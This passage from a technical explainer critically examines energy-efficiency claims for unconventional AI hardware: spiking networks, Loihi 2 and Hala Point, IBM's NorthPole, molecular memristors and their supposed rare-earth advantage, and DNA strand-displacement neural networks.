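- conventional network: 1,000 × 3 × 0.25 = 750 picojoules
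- spiking network: 1,000 × 5 × *r* × 3 = 15,000*r* picojoules

At a spike rate of 2 per cent, the spiking network uses 300 picojoules, less than half as much as the conventional one. At 5 per cent the two use the same amount, and at 10 per cent the spiking network uses twice as much. Even 5 per cent is a very low rate, equivalent to one spike for every four inputs over all five steps.

The full calculation has to include arithmetic and memory access as well as delivery. A spiking network replaces multiplications with additions, which take less energy, and doesn't read the weights of silent inputs, but it has to read and write each neuron's running total at every step. With all of this included, Yan and colleagues calculate a break-even rate of 5.7 per cent for five time steps and four-bit weights. They describe four time steps and a rate of 10 per cent as typical of well-known spiking networks.

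They then took spike rates from real networks and put them into the same energy model. The results for VGG16, an image classifier, on a standard set of small pictures called CIFAR-10 were:

| Time steps | Spiking accuracy (per cent) | Conventional accuracy (per cent) | Spiking energy ÷ conventional energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 1.41 |
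| 7 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 1.97 |

The spiking network saved energy only when it used three time steps. The saving was about 1 per cent, and accuracy was 11 points lower than with seven steps. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with more categories, it used more energy at every setting.

These ratios come from a hardware model, not chip measurements, so the exact values could be well off. But *Sustainable AI* (2025) finds a similar break-even point of about 0.4 spikes per connection, compared with 0.29 for Yan and colleagues' 5.7 per cent. *Sustainable AI* also finds that spikes compare even less favourably with a well-optimised conventional design, except when they are very sparse.

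Other studies report much larger savings, partly because they use different baselines. *STEP* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the energy use of three versions of an image transformer with about 30 million parameters. The estimates were 17.2 millijoules for the spiking version, 43.2 for a conventional version with 32-bit numbers, and 16.5 for a conventional version with low-precision numbers. The spiking version therefore used 60 per cent less energy than the 32-bit version but 4 per cent more than the low-precision one. The low-precision version is the fairer baseline, because anyone trying to save energy would use it.

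Energy estimates that leave out memory also make spiking networks look more efficient than they are. *Spiking Neural Networks for Temporal Processing* (2025) reports that spiking networks are generally about ten times as efficient, and attributes this to the lower energy use of additions. Yet *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that such operations account for just 1 per cent of the energy used by a spiking VGG16. If that is right, making them more efficient would barely reduce the total. Shen and colleagues estimate a much higher share, about two thirds, but they leave out the energy used to read weights.

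Better software could recover some of the loss. Eissa (2025), in *STEMS*, changed the order in which a chip processes a spiking network so that the chip moved neuron states around less. This cut energy use by up to a factor of five on two tasks that use event cameras, which send a signal only when a pixel changes.

Event cameras suit spiking chips well because most of the inputs are inactive most of the time. According to Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, Loihi 2 has achieved gains of "orders of magnitude" on small workloads in devices outside data centres. Kashif and colleagues cite a figure of 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to classify one handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. They don't say how many digits the GPU handled at once, and a large GPU working on a single tiny image would waste nearly all of its power. But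 a battery-powered sensor that handles one input at a time would face that waste in practice, so a small chip that stays idle between events is a sensible choice.

### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. The model's weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, times a shared scale, so the chip can add, subtract or skip an input instead of multiplying it. The model carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text, whereas an ordinary transformer looks back over the whole text for every new token. This suits the chip's neurons, which store their own state. Each of the model's 24 blocks ran on a separate chip.

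The main comparison was with two transformers of similar size running on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA GPU for robots and other devices. The ranges in the table cover text lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Writing: tokens per second | Writing: millijoules per token | Reading: tokens per second | Reading: millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370M model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
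| 400M transformer, Jetson | 12.8–15.2 | 719–1,200 | 849–3,153 | 6.8–11.7 |
| 500M transformer, Jetson | 12.6–15.4 | 785–1,200 | 627–3,861 | 4.4–17.9 |
| 370M model, H100 | 13.2–13.5 | 9,800–10,100 | 11,400–84,600 | 0.9–6.1 |

Loihi 2 generated text about three times as fast as the Jetson, using roughly half the energy. Abreu and colleagues call the results preliminary, and there are good reasons to be cautious about them.

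The Loihi model was less accurate than the 500-million-parameter transformer, averaging about 40 per cent on six language tests compared with 51 per cent. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. Abreu and colleagues didn't score the 400-million-parameter transformer because it was trained on Italian. The transformers also ran with 16-bit numbers, although lower precision would probably have made them faster.

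The H100 results look especially weak. Writing text with a 370-million-parameter transformer, the H100 generated about 22 tokens per second and used at least 5.5 joules per token. In IBM's NorthPole experiment, an H100 serving one request reached 406 tokens per second with a model eight times as large. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports 4.0 joules per token for an H100 serving one request with an 8-billion-parameter model. The 370-million-parameter model is less than a twentieth of that size and shouldn't need more energy per token, so the software was probably at fault. The claim that Loihi 2 uses at least 14 times less energy than an H100 therefore shows very little about the chips' relative efficiency.

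Abreu and colleagues measured one Loihi 2 chip and estimated that the full model would use 59 millijoules per token, but the 24-chip system used 405. When the model writes for a single user, only one chip works at a time, and the others draw power while they wait. The researchers expect to close much of this gap. The system also lacked the layers that convert between tokens and numbers, which would need about seven more chips.

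When reading a prompt, Loihi 2 can process different tokens on all 24 chips at once, which lowers the energy to 3.7 millijoules per token. On a long prompt of 16,000 tokens, the H100 ran the same model almost 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy.

It is also unclear how much spikes contributed to the result. The chips exchanged 16-bit numbers, and the savings probably came mostly from simple weights and nearby memory, which NorthPole also has.

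### Hala Point

Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024 as a research machine. Intel says it can perform up to 20 quadrillion operations per second on conventional deep networks, at more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt.

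According to the small print of the announcement, the test network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, and its input was random noise. Intel had removed nine out of ten connections, and only 10 per cent of the neurons were active. The network didn't perform any task, so it has no accuracy score to compare with other systems.

Intel also says the machine can process 380 trillion synapses per second. If each synapse counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, that is 0.76 quadrillion operations per second, about 26 times fewer than the advertised 20 quadrillion. The advertised figure almost certainly includes operations that the chips skipped because a weight or an input was zero. At full power, the machine would actually perform about 0.3 trillion operations per second per watt.

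Counting skipped operations is reasonable if the thinned-out network does its job as well as the full one. Some networks can lose most of their connections with little harm, but a test on noise can't show whether a useful network would stay accurate at this level of sparsity. Hala Point has one practical advantage over a GPU, since it reached its figure without collecting inputs into batches. That matters for live video, where waiting for a batch to fill causes delay.

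### Where NorthPole's factor of 72.7 comes from

The NorthPole system produced 28,356 tokens per second with 16 cards that drew 672 watts in total, or 42.2 tokens per joule. The H100 produced 406 tokens per second, and Appuswamy and colleagues put its power at 700 watts, which gives 0.58 tokens per joule. By these figures, NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as the H100.

The NorthPole cards were serving 28 requests and the H100 was serving one. As explained earlier, a single request leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic circuits idle. The same paper also includes results for GPUs with more to do:

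| Hardware | Requests at once | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens per joule | NorthPole's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 72.7× |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.8 | 4.78 | 8.8× |
| A100 | 64 | 3,190 | 20.1 | 7.98 | 5.3× |
| L40S | 64 | 3,002 | 21.3 | 8.58 | 4.9× |
| L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 46.3 | 19.18 | 2.2× |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1,772 | 1.0 | 42.19 | – |

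When an H100 processes 16 requests at once instead of one, each user waits about twice as long for a token, but the GPU produces eight times as many tokens in total. This alone reduces NorthPole's lead from 72.7 times to 8.8 times. The table has no result for a single H100 with 64 requests.

The GPU power figures are probably too high as well. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure power at each batch size, so they used one figure per GPU for all of them, and they acknowledge that this may understate GPU efficiency. Verma measured between 259 and 446 watts on an H100 serving 64 requests, depending on the model. If the H100 in IBM's test drew 300 watts, NorthPole would be about 31 times as energy-efficient with one request and 3.8 times with 16.

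Number precision also favoured NorthPole. Both systems stored weights in four bits, but NorthPole also used four bits for most of the values passing through the network, while the GPUs used 16 because the IBM team could not find suitable four-bit software for them. NorthPole performs twice as many operations per cycle at four bits as at eight, so the difference in precision matters, although Appuswamy and colleagues attribute most of NorthPole's advantage to memory bandwidth. The lower precision barely reduced accuracy. The four-bit model scored 0.292 on a coding test, compared with 0.300 for the 16-bit original.

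NorthPole's advantage holds up best on speed for each user. It gave each user a token every millisecond, while none of the GPU set-ups took less than 2.5 milliseconds. Spreading the model over four H100s didn't help. NorthPole is also made with an older 12-nanometre process, compared with 4 nanometres for the H100, so a newer version would probably use less energy. The speed may be worth paying for in applications that need very fast replies, such as an AI agent that has to generate thousands of tokens before it can act.

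Kashif and colleagues repeat the factor of 72.7 as evidence that "event-driven efficiency gains" escape regulation based on counting operations. But NorthPole isn't event-driven, so the comparison doesn't measure any gain from using spikes.

### A larger model on NorthPole

In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025), IBM ran a more useful model, an 8-billion-parameter version of its own Granite, on 84 cards in six servers. The system produced 10,341 tokens per second for 28 users, who each got a token every 2.8 milliseconds. IBM measured the power of the whole servers at 10.0 kilowatts, which comes to about 1 joule per token.

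Verma's measurements of an H100 running Llama 3.1, another model with 8 billion parameters, allow a rough comparison:

| System | Requests at once | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, whole servers | 28 | 0.97 |
| NorthPole, cards only (estimate) | 28 | 0.41 |
| H100, GPU only | 1 | 4.03 |
| H100, GPU only | 16 | 0.29 |
| H100, GPU only | 64 | 0.09 |

The estimate for the cards alone assumes 50 watts each, as in DeBole and colleagues' power budget. On these figures, NorthPole uses far less energy than an H100 with one user and more than an H100 with 16. The comparison isn't exact. The H100 was at a disadvantage because it stored its weights in 16 bits, but it also had shorter texts to process. Verma's test used school mathematics questions, while the NorthPole test used about 1,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of output, and a GPU uses more energy per token on longer texts. *TokenPowerBench*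 (2025) finds that going from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly triples the energy per token for a large model.

Batch size is known to affect energy use per token. *TokenPowerBench* reports that, for every model family it covers, energy per token falls at first as batches grow beyond 32 requests. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) finds that larger batches can lower energy per token on the H100 and its successor, the H200.

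NorthPole's own efficiency fell 17-fold with the larger model, from 42 tokens per joule to about 2.5, counting only the cards. The model has 2.7 times as many parameters, so each token takes more work. DeBole and colleagues also used eight bits instead of four for the values passing through the network, which halves the speed of the arithmetic. Each layer now needed two cards, so the chain had about 80 stages, but there was only enough memory for 28 users. With one token per user in progress, at most about a third of the stages could be working at any moment. Multiplied together, these three effects give a factor of about 16, close to the actual drop.

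Longer conversations make this worse. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the length to 4,096 tokens, there was room for only 14 users, and output halved.

The eight-bit version matched the original model's accuracy, averaging 56.8 per cent on 19 tests compared with the original's 56.4. To reach that accuracy, the team had to retrain the model for up to two weeks, using eight H100s because NorthPole only does inference.

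### What NeuroBench standardises

Makers of neuromorphic chips have long chosen their own benchmark tasks and units. Kashif and colleagues list results in synaptic operations per second, joules per inference and spikes per neuron, from chips including Loihi, NorthPole and SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker2. Converting between these measures requires knowing what the network was doing.

A group of universities and companies proposed NeuroBench in 2023 to fix this. According to Kashif and colleagues, it sets common tasks, such as classifying small images, recognising gestures from an event camera, predicting a signal over time and controlling a device. Researchers can run spiking or conventional networks on neuromorphic chips, GPUs or ordinary processors. They have to report accuracy together with delay, power and energy per input, using shared code and a common format, so a chip maker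 can't report a large energy saving without also showing how accurate the network was.

This would settle many of the arguments about spiking networks, where the main problem is a poorly chosen baseline. It would be less useful for judging NorthPole, since none of the tasks that Kashif and colleagues list involves serving a language model to many people. A fair test of that workload would also have to fix the number of simultaneous requests and the longest acceptable wait for each token.

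## Can molecules replace transistors, and do they need rare earths?

Memristors are circuit elements that store a weight as a conductance. Most use metal oxides, but several groups have built them from molecules. Avoiding rare-earth metals is largely an imaginary advantage of the molecular versions, although a university press release about one such device listed it as a benefit. The molecular devices work, and the best is very precise, but they replace memory cells and multipliers, while the surrounding circuits still use ordinary transistors.

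### Multiplying with a 2 by 2 grid

Take two horizontal wires that cross two vertical wires, with a memristor at each of the four crossings. The conductances, in millisiemens (milliamps per volt), are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 volts | 1 | 3 |
| Row 2, at 0.2 volts | 2 | 0.5 |

By Ohm's law, row 1 sends 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 milliamps into column 1, and row 2 sends 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 milliamps. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so column 1 delivers 0.5 milliamps. Column 2 delivers 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 milliamps. The grid has multiplied the vector (0.1, 0.2) by the matrix to produce (0.5, 0.4), doing all four multiplications at once. A 64 by 64 grid does 4,096 multiplications in one step.

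Designers can store negative weights by shifting the whole matrix instead of using two memristors per weight. In *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors*, Larsh, Biswas and colleagues (2026) simulate a grid that stores each weight *W* between −1 and 1 as (*W* + 1)/2, so −0.6 becomes 0.2. Digital circuits then double each column's result and subtract the sum of the inputs to recover the correct answer.

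### Vanadium and niobium are not rare earths

Lab Manager's *New Molecular Device Has Reconfigurability Reminiscent of Brain Plasticity* reprints a 2021 press release from Texas A&M University. The release gives niobium dioxide and vanadium dioxide as examples of memristor materials, then describes metal oxide memristors as "made of rare-earth elements" and able to work only in restrictive temperature ranges.

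The rare earths are 17 metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides. Vanadium and niobium are transition metals, not rare earths. Third Way's *US Import Dependency and China's Share*, a chart based on US Geological Survey data for 2026, lists vanadium, niobium, yttrium and scandium as critical minerals but marks only the last two as rare earths. The press office may have confused the two categories. Vanadium and niobium are not especially scarce, since mines produce roughly 100,000 tonnes of each a year.

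The temperature claim is partly right. Vanadium dioxide turns from an insulator into a conductor at about 68 °C, and niobium dioxide does so at about 800 °C. In a typical device, current heats a small spot of the oxide past that temperature, and its resistance drops sharply. The spot becomes insulating again as it cools. A vanadium dioxide device stops working in a chip hotter than 68 °C because it conducts all the time, and busy processors often get that hot. Niobium dioxide avoids this problem because no working chip comes near 800 °C, but reaching that temperature takes more power, and the neighbouring materials have to withstand the heat.

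Both oxides lose their conducting state on cooling, so engineers use them mainly to imitate spiking neurons, not to store weights. The usual oxides for storing weights are those of hafnium, tantalum and titanium, which aren't rare earths either. According to *Molecular Mechanism Enabling Linearity and Symmetry in Neuromorphic Elements* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025), missing oxygen atoms or stray metal ions in these devices line up into a conducting filament, which grows or breaks under voltage. This process has no fixed switching temperature.

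Some memristors contain rare earths. Researchers have made these memristors from cerium oxide, yttrium oxide and a compound of praseodymium, calcium, manganese and oxygen. Molecular devices can also contain rare earths. *Toward a Theoretical Roadmap for Organic Memristive Materials* (2025) discusses a terbium-containing molecule as a basis for magnetic memristors.

The amounts of rare earth involved are tiny. A 60-nanometre film of the praseodymium compound contains about 18 micrograms of praseodymium per square centimetre. The chip industry uses roughly 8 million square metres of silicon wafers a year, so coating all of them would take about 1.5 tonnes of praseodymium. Mines produce well over 300,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year. Even if the press release had been right about the ingredients, the use of rare earths would have been a weak reason to look for another material.

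### An iron molecule that switches several times

The number of states its molecule can take is a better selling point for the device in the press release than its ingredients. The molecule is an iron atom with three organic groups, or ligands, attached. It can take up and release as many as six electrons, which gives it seven states, from no extra electrons to six. The researchers put a 40-nanometre film of it between a gold contact and a contact of gold and indium tin oxide.

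An ordinary threshold switch turns on at one voltage, but this film turned off, on, off and on again as the researchers made the voltage more negative. This happened because each change in the number of electrons altered how well the film conducted. A single device can therefore do logic that one threshold switch can't. Suppose each of two inputs adds either nothing or one fixed step to the voltage, and the device conducts at zero steps, blocks at one and conducts again at two. It then conducts only when the inputs match. R. Stanley Williams of Texas A&M described the device's full behaviour as a tree of if-then-else rules, and the team changed the task it performed by changing the voltage pulses.

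T. Venkatesan, a member of the team, said the same functions would take thousands of transistors. However, the film has only two conductance levels, so it would hold one bit if used to store a neural network's weights. The press release suggests future chips could use much less energy but gives no figure and names no chip for comparison.

### 16,520 levels in a ruthenium film

A team at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, including some of the same researchers, built a device much better suited to storing weights. Their Nature paper, *Linear symmetric self-selecting 14-bit kinetic molecular memristors* (2024), describes a 64 by 64 grid of memristors, each with 16,520 conductance levels, or slightly more than 14 bits. Kundu and Goswami put typical grids at between 2 and 6 bits.

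The film is 60 nanometres thick and consists of ruthenium complexes with small negative ions between them. Kundu and Goswami attribute the switching to pairs of neighbouring molecules that share four extra electrons. In the resting state, one molecule has three and the other has one, and current passes poorly. When the electrons split two and two, current passes easily. The electrons move almost instantly, and the ions then shift more slowly into positions that hold the new arrangement in place.

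The ions move slowly, which makes fine control possible. A pulse of 0.9 volts lasting 80 nanoseconds ends before most of them have moved, so it converts only a small share of the pairs. The next pulse converts about the same share, and pulses of −0.75 volts reverse the process. A circuit can therefore raise a weight by 100 levels with 100 pulses, whatever the starting level. In oxide memristors, by contrast, filaments grow unevenly, so the circuit has to write, measure and correct, which Kundu and Goswami say can take several milliseconds per memristor.

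The device also doesn't need the transistor that many memristor grids have at every crossing to stop a write from disturbing the neighbours. In *Linear, symmetric, self-selecting 14-bit molecular memristors*, a preprint of the Nature paper, Sharma, Rath and colleagues report that voltages below 0.83 volts don't change the conductance. They write to one memristor by putting 0.9 volts across it and holding all the other wires at a halfway voltage, so no other memristor receives more than about 0.45 volts.

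A circuit can use all 16,520 levels only if its devices match closely enough. The conductance runs from nearly zero to 5.9 millisiemens, so neighbouring levels are about 357 nanosiemens apart. In the measurements of 3,000 devices that Larsh and colleagues use, a tenth of the values were more than about 168 nanosiemens from their target. That is almost half the gap between levels, so nearly one reading in ten would be closer to a wrong level than to the right one. Halving the number of levels would make such errors rare, so 13 bits is a safer figure for a large grid.

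Larsh and colleagues also simulated the main demonstration by Sharma's team, the reconstruction of an image from the James Webb Space Telescope. Sharma's team reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 74 decibels, or about 12 bits. The simulation reached only 43 decibels, or about 7 bits, even though it left out wire resistance and differences between devices. Larsh and colleagues attribute the remaining error to rounding, imperfect programming and a current that isn't exactly proportional to voltage.

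### Where the factor of 460 comes from

The Nature paper's best-known figure is that the grid uses 460 times less energy than digital computers. It is an estimate for a future chip. Sharma and colleagues built their test board for precision, not efficiency, so they worked out the energy from the published specifications of better components:

- One pass through the grid counts as 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 operations, and at 20 million passes a second that makes 164 billion operations per second.
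- The 64 amplifiers and 12-bit converters that read the columns would draw 40 milliwatts.
- Dividing the two gives 4.1 trillion operations per second per watt.

An 18-core Intel Haswell processor performs 8.96 billion operations per second per watt, about 460 times fewer than the molecular design. Sharma and colleagues also report a 220-fold advantage over NVIDIA's K80 GPU. Both chips date from 2014, ten years before the paper. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 imply about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, or 2.8 trillion at eight bits, so most of the 460-fold gap comes from the age of the chips. A second design in the same preprint, with 13-bit converters, reaches only 0.7 trillion.

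The estimate also leaves out the converters that supply the input voltages, and it probably underestimates the grid's power. Sharma and colleagues multiply 0.1 volts by 20 milliamps to get 2 milliwatts. But 20 milliamps is roughly the current in a single column when every input is at 0.1 volts and the memristors are at half their maximum conductance. All 64 columns would then draw about 120 milliwatts. With inputs spread evenly between zero and 0.1 volts, the grid would draw about 40 milliwatts, as much as the amplifiers and converters together, and the efficiency would fall to about 2 trillion.

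The comparison of computing steps also overstates the grid's advantage. Sharma and colleagues count 26,256 steps on the grid for each colour of the telescope image and 107.5 million on a digital computer. The digital figure assumes 4,096 multiplications for every 64 numbers, but a standard shortcut, the fast Fourier transform, needs about 200. Neural networks have no equivalent shortcut for their matrices, so this objection applies only to the image demonstration.

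### Seventeen related molecules

IISc later studied how the choice of molecule determines a device's behaviour. In *Molecularly Engineered Memristors for Reconfigurable Neuromorphic Functionalities* (2026), Pallavi Gaur and colleagues varied the ligands and ions around the ruthenium. IISc's *Encoding Adaptive Intelligence in Molecular Matter by Design* (2025) gives the number of complexes as 17. Some devices switched abruptly between two or three levels and others changed smoothly, with conductances spanning six orders of magnitude. A single device could also act as a memory cell, a logic gate or an artificial synapse, depending on the pulses it received.

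Larsh and colleagues show that the choice of ion strongly affects how the device switches. With tetrafluoroborate, the ion in the 14-bit device, conductance rises in nearly equal steps. Hexafluorophosphate is slightly larger and meets a lower energy barrier, so switching starts sooner and conductance deviates from a straight line by about 25 per cent. Tetraphenylborate is almost twice the size of tetrafluoroborate and barely moves during a short pulse, so the only switching is abrupt and occurs above 2 volts.

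| Device | What the researchers built | Resolution | Stated efficiency | Chips compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron complex | Single memristors and simple logic circuits | 2 levels | No figure | None |
| 14-bit ruthenium complex | 64 by 64 grid on a test board | 16,520 levels | 4.1 trillion operations per second per watt, estimated | Intel Haswell and NVIDIA K80, both from 2014 |
| 17 ruthenium complexes | Memristors with different ligands and ions | 2 levels, 3 levels or continuous | No figure | None |

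### How much ruthenium a film needs

Ruthenium is far scarcer than the metals it would replace. IPA (2026), the trade association for the platinum-group metals, estimates that mines produced around 30 tonnes in 2025, more than 90 per cent of it in South Africa. Demand is already rising because hard disks for AI data centres contain ruthenium. The price reached about $1,750 an ounce in March 2026, up from $560 a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Ruthenium prices hit record high as AI boom squeezes supply* (2026). Johnson Matthey (2026) expects demand to exceed supply in 2026.

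The film needs very little ruthenium, however. The metal makes up about 12 per cent of the complex by weight. Assuming a typical density for such compounds of 1.5 grams per cubic centimetre, a 60-nanometre film contains about 1.1 micrograms of ruthenium per square centimetre, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Coating all the silicon wafers that the industry uses in a year would take around 90 kilograms, or 0.3 per cent of annual mine production. If the coating process wasted nine tenths of the material, the share would be 3 per cent, which could affect the price of ruthenium in a tight market but would not prevent the chips from being built.

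### From a test board to a chip factory

Wire resistance is a more serious limit. In the IISc grid, each stretch of wire between neighbouring crossings has a resistance of 0.4 to 0.5 ohms, which adds up to about 54 ohms to and from the farthest memristor. The memristor has only about 170 ohms at its highest conductance, so it would receive about three quarters of the intended voltage. Sharma and colleagues correct for this by raising the writing voltage and adding a row of memristors to supply the missing current. They also expect larger grids to be more efficient, but in a 256 by 256 grid with the same wiring, the wires to and from the farthest memristor would have more resistance than the memristor at its highest conductance.

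Larsh and colleagues calculate a voltage loss of 1.3 per cent for a 64 by 64 grid, but they assume a writing current of 0.35 milliamps. A memristor at full conductance would draw about 5 milliamps at 0.9 volts.

Smaller memristors would use less power but have fewer levels. Larsh and colleagues cite a projection of under 100 attojoules per write for a cell 10 nanometres across, compared with 0.19 nanojoules for the present cell, which is about a micrometre across. At the density assumed above, a 10-nanometre cell would hold around 6,400 molecules, or 3,200 pairs. If each pair is in one of two states, the cell can't have more than about 3,200 levels, which is too few for 14-bit resolution (16,384 levels). *Molecular HDD logic for encrypted massive data storage* describes another ruthenium memory with 96 levels and about 200 molecules per unit.

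Differences between devices look manageable so far. Sharma and colleagues measured 900 memristors ten times each and found closely matching curves. The film's height varied by less than a nanometre over areas 25 micrometres wide, but a factory would need similar uniformity across a wafer 300 millimetres wide. Neural networks may also tolerate much variation. When Larsh and colleagues simulated a small digit classifier with realistic noise, it reached 95.3 per cent accuracy, against about 96.1 per cent in ordinary software. A digit classifier would probably do nearly as well with far fewer than 14 bits, so this result is weak evidence for their conclusion that 14-bit precision survives in realistic conditions.

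Sharma and colleagues found no degradation in the device after a billion cycles, and a training run with a million updates would write each weight only about a million times. The grid also kept its contents for seven months without power, but it is less clear how long the weights would last in a hot chip. Kundu and Goswami measured an energy barrier for the moving ions of only about five times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, far too low to hold a lone ion in place for months. They attribute the stability to interactions among many molecules, and heat could weaken these interactions.

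Integration with silicon is the least advanced part of the work. The IISc grid sits on a circuit board with separate converters, switches and a microcontroller. IISc's *Neuromorphic platform presents huge leap forward in computing efficiency* (2024) suggested that the technology could let laptops and smartphones train large language models. In it, Sreetosh Goswami said the team he led was well on the way to a complete chip. At the end of 2025, the team was still working to put the materials onto silicon.

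The gold contacts are part of the difficulty, because gold atoms spread easily through silicon and spoil transistors. Chip factories therefore keep gold away from transistors. Sharma and colleagues showed that the film also works with a top contact of indium tin oxide, but the bottom contact was still gold. Heat is another problem, because factories build a chip's metal wiring at up to about 400 °C, which few organic films would survive. Manufacturers would probably have to add the molecules last, on top of finished transistors.

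## Can DNA reactions run a neural network?

DNA reactions have run small neural networks since 2011. The newest kind learns from examples inside the test tube, as Cherry and Qian report in *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (2025). These networks can tell a few handwritten digits apart, but each classification takes hours and usually uses up the reactants in the tube. They make more sense as medical tests, where the input already consists of molecules, than as a replacement for chips.

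### How one strand pushes off another

DNA strands are chains built from four bases, A, T, C and G. A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so two strands with complementary sequences bind together. In strand displacement, a loose strand replaces one strand of a bound pair. It first binds to a short exposed stretch of the other strand, called the toehold. The new strand and the old one then compete for each further position, and the boundary between them moves back and forth at random, one base pair at a time. If the boundary reaches the far end, the old strand detaches. It can't easily rebind, because the new strand now covers the toehold.

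A strand on a short toehold often falls off before it displaces anything. According to *Design of DNA Strand Displacement Reactions* (Jurinović, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), each extra base in the toehold makes the reaction about ten times faster, up to a limit at seven or eight bases. Designers can therefore make one of two competing reactions happen first by giving it a longer toehold. Two extra bases make it roughly a hundred times faster, and the classifier below depends on this difference in speed.

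### A classifier with four pixels

For example, an image of 2 by 2 pixels has pixels 1 and 2 in the top row and pixels 3 and 4 below them. Each pixel has a DNA strand with its own sequence. The experimenter adds the strand if the pixel is dark and leaves it out if the pixel is white. The network has to classify the image as more like the top row (pixels 1 and 2) or the left column (pixels 1 and 3).

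The weights are amounts of DNA complexes, one kind for each connection. Here there are four: pixel 1 to "row", pixel 2 to "row", pixel 1 to "column" and pixel 3 to "column". Each has a concentration of 50 nanomolar, or about 30 trillion molecules per millilitre. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, used the same concentrations in a four-pixel network. If pixels 1 and 2 are dark, four things happen:

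1. **Multiplication.** Each pixel strand releases an intermediate strand from its weight complexes. A fuel strand then frees the pixel strand to do the same again, until the complexes run out. The amount released therefore equals the weight, however few pixel strands there were.
2. **Addition.** Further reactions turn everything released for "row" into one kind of strand, and everything for "column" into another. The row total is 50 + 50 = 100 nanomolar and the column total is 50.
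3. **Competition.** An annihilator complex grabs one row strand and one column strand at a time and turns both into waste. This removes 50 of each and leaves 50 row strands and no column strands.
4. **Output.** The surviving row strands slowly release 100 nanomolar of an output strand from a separate stock, and the output strand switches on a fluorescent dye.

The competition has to finish before the output starts, so the annihilator has the longer toehold.

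If only pixel 1 is dark, both totals are 50 and the strands cancel out. The same happens whenever pixels 2 and 3 are both dark or both white, so half of the 16 possible images have no answer. Cherry's network classified the other eight correctly. Images with two wrong pixels gave cleaner results than perfect ones. For example, dark pixels 2 and 4 give totals of 50 and 0. The lead is the same as before, but there are no column strands that could escape the annihilator and light the wrong dye.

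### From four neurons to nine digits

The 2011 network, by Lulu Qian, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck, had four artificial neurons and could recall four patterns of four bits each. It was a Hopfield network, in which every neuron keeps influencing the others until the pattern settles. Concentrations can't be negative, so the network needed two kinds of strand for every value, one for the positive part and one for the negative. Cherry considers this design very hard to extend beyond four bits.

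In 2018, Cherry and Qian switched to the winner-take-all design described above, which needs only positive weights. They shrank handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, to 10 by 10 pixels and kept the 20 darkest pixels of each. They set the weights by averaging 100 examples of each digit on an ordinary computer, then mixed DNA in concentrations that matched the weights. For example, they used 3.6 nanomolar for one pixel of the 6 and 6.2 nanomolar for one pixel of the 7. A different mixture of the same molecules could classify other patterns.

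The network for telling 6 from 7 classified all 36 test images correctly, and a network for the digits 1 to 9 did the same with all 99 of its test images. The chemistry therefore did the arithmetic reliably, but the researchers picked images that the networks should classify correctly, leaving out those where the two largest totals would be close. This restriction is mild for 6 and 7, since about 90 per cent of the images in the collection are clear enough. It is severe for nine digits because that network is a weak classifier. Even in theory, it would classify only 47 per cent of images correctly, and fewer than half of those have a safe margin. That leaves about 23 per cent of all images, while guessing would get 11 per cent right.

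The weakness comes from a design that reduces the number of annihilators. Nine digits form 36 pairs, and each pair would need its own annihilator. Cherry and Qian instead arranged the digits in a 3 by 3 table and ran two contests of three, one to find the row and one to find the column. This needs only six annihilators, but each contest has to treat the three different digits in a row or column as one category.

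In general, a network that stores *m* patterns of *n* pixels needs

*nm* + 2*n* + 4*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)/2

kinds of molecule. For ten digits at MNIST's original 28 by 28 pixels, that is 9,493. On a chip, another weight takes a byte or two of memory and wires keep the signals apart. In a test tube, it takes a new molecule that must not react with the thousands of others it will bump into.

In 2022, Hao Pei's group at East China Normal University went further with a network of more than 500 DNA strands that sorted 144-bit patterns into 32 categories. The network's weights also came from a computer.

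### Learning from molecular examples

*Enzymatic Weight Update Algorithm for DNA-Based Molecular Learning* (2019) describes a way to train DNA on the digits 6 and 7 through repeated rounds of laboratory work in which enzymes joined strands. Cherry and Qian's 2025 system needs no enzymes, and it both learns and classifies in one tube.

The tube starts with blocked weight complexes for every combination of pixel and digit. A training example consists of the strands for an image's dark pixels plus a label strand for the correct digit. Huang and Noh (2025), in *DNA Circuits That Learn*, explain that each example releases activator strands specific to its label. These build up during training and then turn blocked complexes into working weights. The network therefore stores what it has learned as a set of concentrations.

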